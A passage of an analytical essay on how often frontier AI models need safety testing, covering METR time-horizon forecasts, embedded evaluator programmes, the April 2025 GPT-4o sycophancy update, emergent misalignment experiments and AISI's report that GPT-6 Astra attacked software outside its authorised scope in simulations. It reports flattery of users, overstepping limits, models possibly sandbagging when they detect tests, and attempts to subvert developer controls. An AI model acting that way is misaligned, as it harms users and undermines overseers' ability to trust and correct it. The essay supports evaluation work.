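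The next arrangement looks more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see some information, including customer data and, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive.

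This kind of access could partly fix the weakness in Anthropic's current policy. Evaluators who follow internal models from week to week can see whether the company is slow to recognise that one of them is significantly riskier, and can say so publicly. They may also notice a change that occurs between two Risk Reports. Containment monitors in French nuclear plants serve a similar purpose between full tests.

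OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and the research groups Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing and internal use, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to find out how well they capture behaviour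 such as deception.

The Transluce review matters particularly for intervals, because a trend in OpenAI's internal results is only as good as the evaluations behind it.

Several researchers thought that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI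 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

The limits on conversation with staff could matter more than they seem to. At Davis-Besse, an inspector free to talk to staff might have connected the clogged filters with the acid in the air coolers. Even full access will achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators' conclusions carry little weight in decisions about development.

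The OpenAI pilots are also short. If Transluce and Apollo began work when OpenAI announced the programme, Transluce will finish around the end of December 2026 and Apollo in the middle of March 2027. Unless the agreements are extended, both will then again have access to OpenAI's models only when OpenAI invites them.

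## Forecasting when AI capabilities will cross a threshold

Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval in 2024 partly because it assumed its models would keep improving smoothly. If they do, an evaluator could extend the trend in AI ability to estimate when it will cross a threshold, as a drug company does with an assay. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, the non-profit whose staff now work inside Anthropic. METR measures AI ability in hours of human work.

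### Tasks timed on people

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is the script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours.

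The researchers recruited professionals to attempt the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had no such times and made estimates. They then ran each model on each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the task's length and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the chance of success on a task of that length is 1/(1 + 1). If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as *h* and a 10% chance on tasks nine times as long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so β was typically between about 0.8 and 1.

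The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for AI models, but an unusually easy selection raises every model's horizon together and has little effect on the doubling time. The researchers were therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon, though an evaluator needs both to schedule a test.

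### From a doubling time to a test date

Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 2 hours and that the threshold is 16 hours. The horizon must double three times to reach it. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks and found much shorter doubling times for recent models:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 2 hours to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Released from 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 207 days | 621 days |
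| Released since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 393 days |
| Released since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 267 days |

If the last row is right, an evaluator who planned on the first would expect the crossing 354 days too late, almost a year.

Most of the difference between the doubling-time estimates comes from the choice of starting date. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 109 days for models since 2024. The new tasks reduce the estimate since 2024 to 89 days. They also reduce the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because recent models such as GPT-5 scored better on them and two versions of GPT-4 scored worse. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, so the trends on the two sets describe slightly different quantities. These results alone don't show whether the pace since 2024 will last.

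The formula for the longest safe interval uses the fastest plausible rate, so the evaluator should plan on a doubling time of 89 days or less. If stronger safeguards take two months to prepare, the next test can wait 207 days. But capabilities also rise in jumps, because developers release new models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Setting aside one doubling for such a jump reduces the wait to 118 days, compared with the forecast of 621 days.

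Measurement error can be so large that an evaluator cannot establish that any margin remains before the threshold. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, a line of models now at 5 hours would reach a 16-hour threshold in about five months, and one at 12 hours would reach it in about five weeks. One at 66 hours would have crossed it long ago.

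Doubling times for more specific abilities have been no steadier. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which cuts the time for three doublings from two years to about fourteen months. Two models then exceeded both trends, so even an evaluator who adopted each new estimate promptly would have underestimated them.

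### A rate that progress itself may change

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

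If METR is right that AI progress has sped up, six months between tests would now cover as much progress as a year used to. The trend would then be more like a tablet whose breakdown products speed up its further breakdown than a pipe that corrodes at a steady rate.

The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. METR's estimate also relies on an index of easily verified tasks, and METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Even if they are right, an evaluator who had planned on the old rate would still test too late.

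Outsiders may also notice such a change late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), Mowshowitz points out that the case for acceleration is weaker when it rests only on released models. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9 times. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy.

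### When models outgrow the test

A test cannot measure growth in capability beyond its hardest tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires both tasks that a model fails and tasks that it completes, and the strongest models now complete some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

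METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In June it gave three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later entry in the tracker's log as of 6 October. At a doubling time of 89 days, the leading model's time horizon would have grown about fivefold between 8 May and the end of November, when new data would have been most useful for the forecast.

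Some forecasters have replaced the missing measurements with predictions. Naam describes a rule of thumb in which the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates are a useful reason to test sooner but a much weaker reason to wait, because they assume that a relationship fitted on shorter tasks also holds for longer ones.

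Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give reason to doubt that. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to what METR assumes, so the three doublings from 2 to 16 hours may well be comparable steps. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the pattern should continue for longer tasks. If tasks of 20 to 200 hours turned out to be nearly equal in difficulty, one modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from 20 hours to 200.

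METR is also trying a measure based on cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had been competing since 2024. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The method gives a graded result instead of a pass or a fail, but it is new, and an evaluator would need several rounds of results to calculate a rate of change.

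*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, observes that the best models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. Scores of 97%, 98% and 98% from three successive models may be steady only because the test has no harder tasks left, so they don't justify a longer testing interval by themselves. An evaluator can prevent this problem by including tasks well above the threshold and building a new test when a score nears the maximum.

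### Whether the measured tasks are the dangerous ones

The horizon also depends on the success rate that an evaluator chooses. In Metavert's copy of METR's data, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, at four hours. An evaluator tracking only the 80% horizon would have seen it barely change and then more than triple. Some of this pattern may be noise, since the confidence intervals are wide, but the evaluator would have had to set a testing interval using the same figures.

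Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success rates does not address reliable performance. This is a fair complaint about an AI bookkeeper, but it is less persuasive about a dangerous ability, because an attacker can ignore the failures. A program that broke into half the networks it tried would be extremely dangerous, and one that broke into a tenth of them might be too.

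But repeated attempts help less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An attacker whose model fails on one target will therefore often fail there again, but can move to another. Six runs of one task also give evaluators much less evidence than six separate tasks, so the rule of three would overstate what a clean record shows.

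Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the sample of people timed on them as small and biased. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged but can shift the crossing date. A tenfold error shifts it by 3.3 doublings, or nearly ten months at 89 days each.

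Naam makes the strongest case that the benchmark overstates what models can do in real work. Using data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, he calculates that their models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure, which he adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, is still about 33 times shorter than an estimate based on benchmarks. It also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's trend imply.

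For a threshold on automated AI research, this deserves a lot of weight, because real tasks are what matter. An evaluator with several rounds of such data might be able to justify a longer interval than METR's trend supports. The argument is weaker for hacking because a break-in, like METR's tasks, often has a clear goal, and the attacker's software can check automatically for success.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

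On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, the best AI score was 0.50% in March 2026 and 62.7% on 3 September. An evaluator who tested at those two times would have seen the score go from near zero to far beyond most thresholds, which is a sudden failure by the definition used here. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real or result from how they score the tests.

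*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from smaller models' results cannot predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence is a "mirage" that appears only when researchers use an all-or-nothing or otherwise nonlinear scoring method.

Their point is easiest to see in a task with ten steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the success rate on one step raised to the tenth power:

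| Success on each step | Failure on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 60% |

The failure rate on each step halves from one row to the next. One halving before the first row, it would have been 40%, and the model would have finished only 0.6% of tasks. On a test of a hundred such tasks, the model would have scored zero more often than not. Someone who had scored the individual steps could have predicted the later rise, even though task scores of 0%, 11%, 35% and 60% make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

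*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, so that success rates fall exponentially with task length. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a bigger gap, with the 80% horizon between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, so a single constant risk does not quite fit METR's mixture of tasks.

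Scoring each step can thus reveal gradual change before some failures that would otherwise seem sudden. But the jump on the whole task still matters. An attacker who needs all ten steps gets almost nothing from a model that usually fails at one of them, so the danger can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill improves gradually. An evaluator should therefore use the step scores to forecast and set the threshold on the whole task.

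Some jumps in ability remain even with better scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a counterexample to the claim that the scoring method produces all such jumps, though it does not show how often dangerous abilities work this way. It also suggests using added layers as a trigger for retesting, since a developer always knows when it has added them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. In some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting values split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. A smooth average over such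 runs would do little to predict the next model, which is a single run.

### How long a crossing can go undetected

The calculations above assume that the first test after a crossing will detect it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when tests are imperfect. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and take the evaluators' estimate to be the highest level that any test has detected. If tests detect danger at a rate *k* for each unit of the scale, the chance that all the tests between the threshold and the model's true level *y* miss it is:

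e^(−*k*(*y* − 5))

They compare a strong set of tests with a set a quarter as sensitive. If danger rises by one unit per period, the strong tests detect the crossing after half a period on average and the weak ones after one and a half. When danger reaches 10, the weak tests have still missed the crossing in just under 10% of cases. A *k* of 0.5 reproduces that figure, because e^(−2.5) is about 8%.

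The results get much worse if evaluators have few tests above the threshold. When the detection rate drops to 0.1 at level 6 and above, the weak set of tests misses 40% of crossings. Its average detection delay falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, but only because the average excludes undetected crossings, so an evaluator who judged the tests by past delays would wrongly think they had improved. If the threshold is above the level where the detection rate drops, even the strong set misses more than 80% of crossings.

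These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that the detection rates of real evaluations are hard to infer. They also assume a single scale of danger and no false alarms. Still, the interval formula should add the detection delay to the response time. If danger rises by one unit every three months, an average delay of 1.5 units means that four and a half months pass before anyone begins to respond. The delay would be longer if models recognised the tests and underperformed.

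Bova and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on past trends when deciding what to test. If evaluators design their next tests around the level the trend predicts, they will have few tests at the level a faster-moving model reaches. They can then underestimate the acceleration and aim the following tests at the wrong level too. The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

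*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates what happens when the evaluation budget is too small. Bova projected model ability every three months from 2025 to 2030, using METR's seven-month doubling time, and estimated from METR's data that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A complete evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When the budget can't cover all of them, the simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

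Bova then compared two ways of measuring ability from the results. One is METR's fitted curve, with a threshold of 2²⁰ seconds, or about twelve days. The other is a weighted score, in which success on harder tasks counts for more, with an equivalent threshold. The fitted curve detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts. The weighted score detected it late and, as the cuts deepened, more often failed to detect it by 2030.

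The weighted score fails because dropping the hardest tasks removes the points that a dangerous model would have earned. A fitted curve can be extended past the missing tasks, but the simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve that this method fits. Bova also gave every model the same slope for simplicity, although he found that real slopes varied considerably. The threshold is about 18 times METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Bova's results are a good argument against simply adding up scores, but they provide little evidence of how well a fitted curve would work if long tasks didn't follow the same pattern, as Nguyen and Fithian think they might not.

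### Predicting harmful help between human studies

For some dangers, the best test is an experiment on people. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do on a safe stand-in for a harmful task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the first group's performance divided by the second's. If participants score 40 with the model and 20 without it, the uplift is 2. These studies can take months, so developers cannot repeat one for every new version.

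Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmarks in the meantime:

predicted uplift = β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights β from earlier human studies. For cyberattacks, the benchmarks might cover general coding and exploit writing. The developer would put each minor version's scores into the formula and run human studies only as spot checks and on versions whose predicted uplift exceeded a set limit. A longer interval between expensive tests is easier to accept when a cheap test runs in between, as with the air monitors in French containments.

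So far this is only a proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues did not fit such a formula, and their table of nine earlier evaluations shows why it would be difficult. The number of participants was not disclosed for four of them, and only one has public data. The smallest reported groups had eight people each. Four evaluations had no uplift figure, and the five that did had nine figures between them, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, for several different tasks. A formula with even three benchmarks could match nine such figures by chance.

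The formula would also have to predict uplift for models stronger than any in the studies, where errors in its weights matter most. A saturated benchmark would add another error, because its score would barely change while uplift kept rising. Because the prediction determines whether a human study is run, an underestimate would prevent the study that could have revealed the error. The spot checks therefore need to happen on fixed dates, or after a fixed number of model versions, regardless of what the formula predicts.

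### Yearly reports

The time horizon grows 3.4-fold in a year if it doubles every 207 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously, with systems that can detect sudden changes as well as extrapolate trends. They also want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Language models wrote most of their first draft, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised, so the recommendations are better read as reasoned advice than as new evidence.

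The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began as an annual publication. In October 2025 it started issuing interim updates because the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

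## Sudden changes between AI model versions

A pipe wall loses only a little metal each month, so its thickness next month will be close to its thickness now. A new version of an AI model may differ much more from the previous one, because the developer has trained it again in between. Ability tends to rise from one version to the next, which makes forecasts like METR's possible, but behaviour can change in either direction, and a single update can change it a lot.

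### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, with a new version. The company expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

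OpenAI removed the update about four days after completing the release. That was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

To train an update like this one, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which people sometimes use to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

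Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Separate tests can easily miss a combined effect. Suppose four adjustments each raise the share of sycophantic answers by two percentage points, and reviewers would notice only a rise of five or more. All four would pass, but together they would add eight points. The adjustments may also interact, and ten of them can form 45 pairs.

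OpenAI tested the combined version before releasing it. The offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But it had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the A/B test partly measured whether that training had worked. Users who liked being flattered would have raised the model's scores in both training and the A/B test.

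Some of the expert testers disliked the change in tone and style, and a few said that the model "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it later said that choosing the numbers was the wrong decision. The decision is harder to judge without hindsight, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. Still, it could have spent a few days asking them what felt off, with little downside.

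No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not include their work. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The makers of ranitidine also failed to measure the quantity that mattered, but they had much less reason to suspect a problem.

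### What the earlier updates could show

OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Suppose it had tested five earlier updates for sycophancy and all had passed. If every update has the same chance of failing, five passes put the 95% upper bound on that chance at 45%. Even this weak assurance would not have applied to the April update, because OpenAI had just changed the rewards to include a signal that none of the earlier updates had used. Relying on the earlier passes would have repeated the error Alaska Airlines made when it relied on past experience with its jackscrews while greasing them less often.

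The real record was even weaker evidence, because the good results were for mathematics, coding and other qualities, and gave no indication of whether the next version would flatter people.

Testing on a shorter calendar interval would not have helped either. On Wednesday 23 April a tester would have examined the old version, and a week later users had already found the problem. The useful time to test was between the end of training and the release. OpenAI did test then, but the problem stayed hidden, so users experienced it as a sudden failure.

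OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Both measures address the hidden failure, and neither depends on how often OpenAI tests.

### When a changed habit looks like a lost ability

Two years earlier, researchers had shown how much a model could change behind an unchanged name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tests to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models:

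| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on whether a number is prime | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Direct answers to sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same, using a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programs that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputed many readers' view that the first row proved GPT-4 was getting worse. They noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic. They then tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed composite. GPT-3.5 had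 switched the other way, from composite to prime.

A test with equal numbers of primes and composites would have shown how little ability either version had to tell them apart. A model that answers "prime" in a fraction *q* of cases, whatever the number, is right about a fraction *q* of the primes and 1 − *q* of the composites, so its average score is 50% for any *q*. By this calculation, the March version (*q* = 0.976) and the June version (*q* = 0.024) would both have scored 50%.

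Chen and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that GPT-4 had stopped working through the problem in steps. Its average response had shrunk from 821 characters to fewer than four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this, but found that even when a model wrote out the steps, it usually listed the possible divisors without trying them. The fall in the last row came from a change in formatting. The June version put quotation marks around its code, so the code no longer ran as delivered. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether it was otherwise correct.

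The reply seems right about ability, but GPT-4's behaviour still changed just as much, and software that relied on its answers would still have broken. The same flaw can make a safety score misleading. The models were not supposed to answer any of the 100 sensitive questions directly, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. GPT-4's fall from 21% to 5% may mean that it had become better at recognising harmful requests, or only that it refused more often. An evaluator can tell which by including harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones.

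Chen and colleagues also tested the models on visual puzzles, where both improved by about two percentage points. For over 90% of the puzzles, the March and June versions gave exactly the same output. Someone who repeated only that test would have concluded that almost nothing had changed and that the next test could wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model's ability to stay roughly constant between versions and its behaviour to vary, because developers seldom repeat the expensive first stage of training but fine-tune regularly. This was a reasonable rule in 2023, but it is less reliable now that, by Anthropic's estimate, fine-tuning and other later improvements account for much of the progress in ability.

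### Why narrow training can have wide effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behavior on others, so it is unsafe for a developer to retest only that subject and leave the rest until later. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on examples of an AI assistant supplying computer code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model whose parameters are public.

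In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself make a model harmful. In another, fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational did not have it either. Because that code was also insecure, the effect apparently depended on whether the examples implied an assistant that slips flaws into people's programs or one that helps with a lesson.

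Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, later compared OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into patterns called features. Several of the features that changed corresponded to unpleasant characters, and one "toxic persona" feature controlled the harmful behaviour more than any other. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment with other kinds of training data, and with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

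*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters. Artificially strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in the misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. The researchers traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misbehave, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs written from the same material did. A developer therefore cannot tell from the subject of new data alone whether it will make a model misbehave.

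Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, in addition to moving the assistant towards a darker character. Under either explanation, the amount of training poorly predicts how much behaviour will change. If a few hundred examples can undo a broad change in behaviour, a rule that calls for a new test after a fourfold rise in effective compute will miss important updates.

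These experiments show that narrow training can have wide effects, but not how often ordinary updates have such effects. The researchers deliberately chose harmful data. Flattery is also a milder fault than the ones they produced, and nobody has shown that the GPT-4o update changed the model's behavior through the same features.

Wang and colleagues used the toxic persona feature to predict whether a model would be misaligned. Measuring this feature in every version could be a useful extra test. It would give developers a graded result, and the safety margin might shrink before the model's answers became harmful. The test would cover only features that researchers already know about, so it could not replace tests of behaviour.

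### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI gave each model a security task with a limited scope and counted how often it completed an attack on software outside that scope. It tested Astra before its public release, with the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as zero for GPT-5.5, 6.3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for Astra.

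Suppose an evaluator had run this test on each model in turn, with a threshold of 20%. After Sol, the margin would have been 13.7 points and the largest rise so far 6.3 points. Ignoring response time, the interval formula would have allowed two more versions before the next test. Astra's rise of nearly 23 points would alone have exceeded the margin.

If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives both percentages is 48, with three attacks by Sol and fourteen by Astra. With 48 runs each, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred comparisons. GPT-5.5's clean result would be weaker evidence, because 48 runs without an attack are compatible with a true attack rate of about 6%, close to Sol's.

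Part of the increase may come from how Astra interpreted an ambiguous reply. It often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. The older models never asked. But Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the scope explicitly. AISI's main reservation about the result was that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation.

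OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its system card for Astra, where it calls the model better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as circumventing controls in realistic browsing and office settings.

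Both sets of results can be correct. For example, 99% of a model's work might be ordinary and 1% might resemble AISI's test. If the new version cut the violation rate from 2% to 1% in ordinary work but raised it from 6.3% to 29.2% in the rest, the overall rate would fall from about 2.0% to 1.3%. That fall would seem to support less frequent testing, even though the most dangerous behaviour had become nearly five times as common. Developers should therefore track the trend in each situation separately and base the testing interval on the worst one, as drug companies do with the attributes of a tablet.

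Astra's ability also jumped. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Sol's failures did not show how close it was to succeeding, because the result was only pass or fail.

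The pass-or-fail result also doesn't show the difference between the two Astra versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time for a successful run as 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the cost fell from $429 to $168. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If Sol faced the same network, though, the error does not explain why Sol failed and the newer models succeeded.

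### Counting changes instead of days

The obvious remedy is to test after every change to the model, however soon it follows the last one. Developers' frameworks already contain triggers for retesting, mostly after large changes, but it is hard to decide which changes should count. OpenAI thought its April update was subtle, and concluded afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would mean also testing the new system prompt it wrote on the Sunday night, which changed the model's behaviour without any training.

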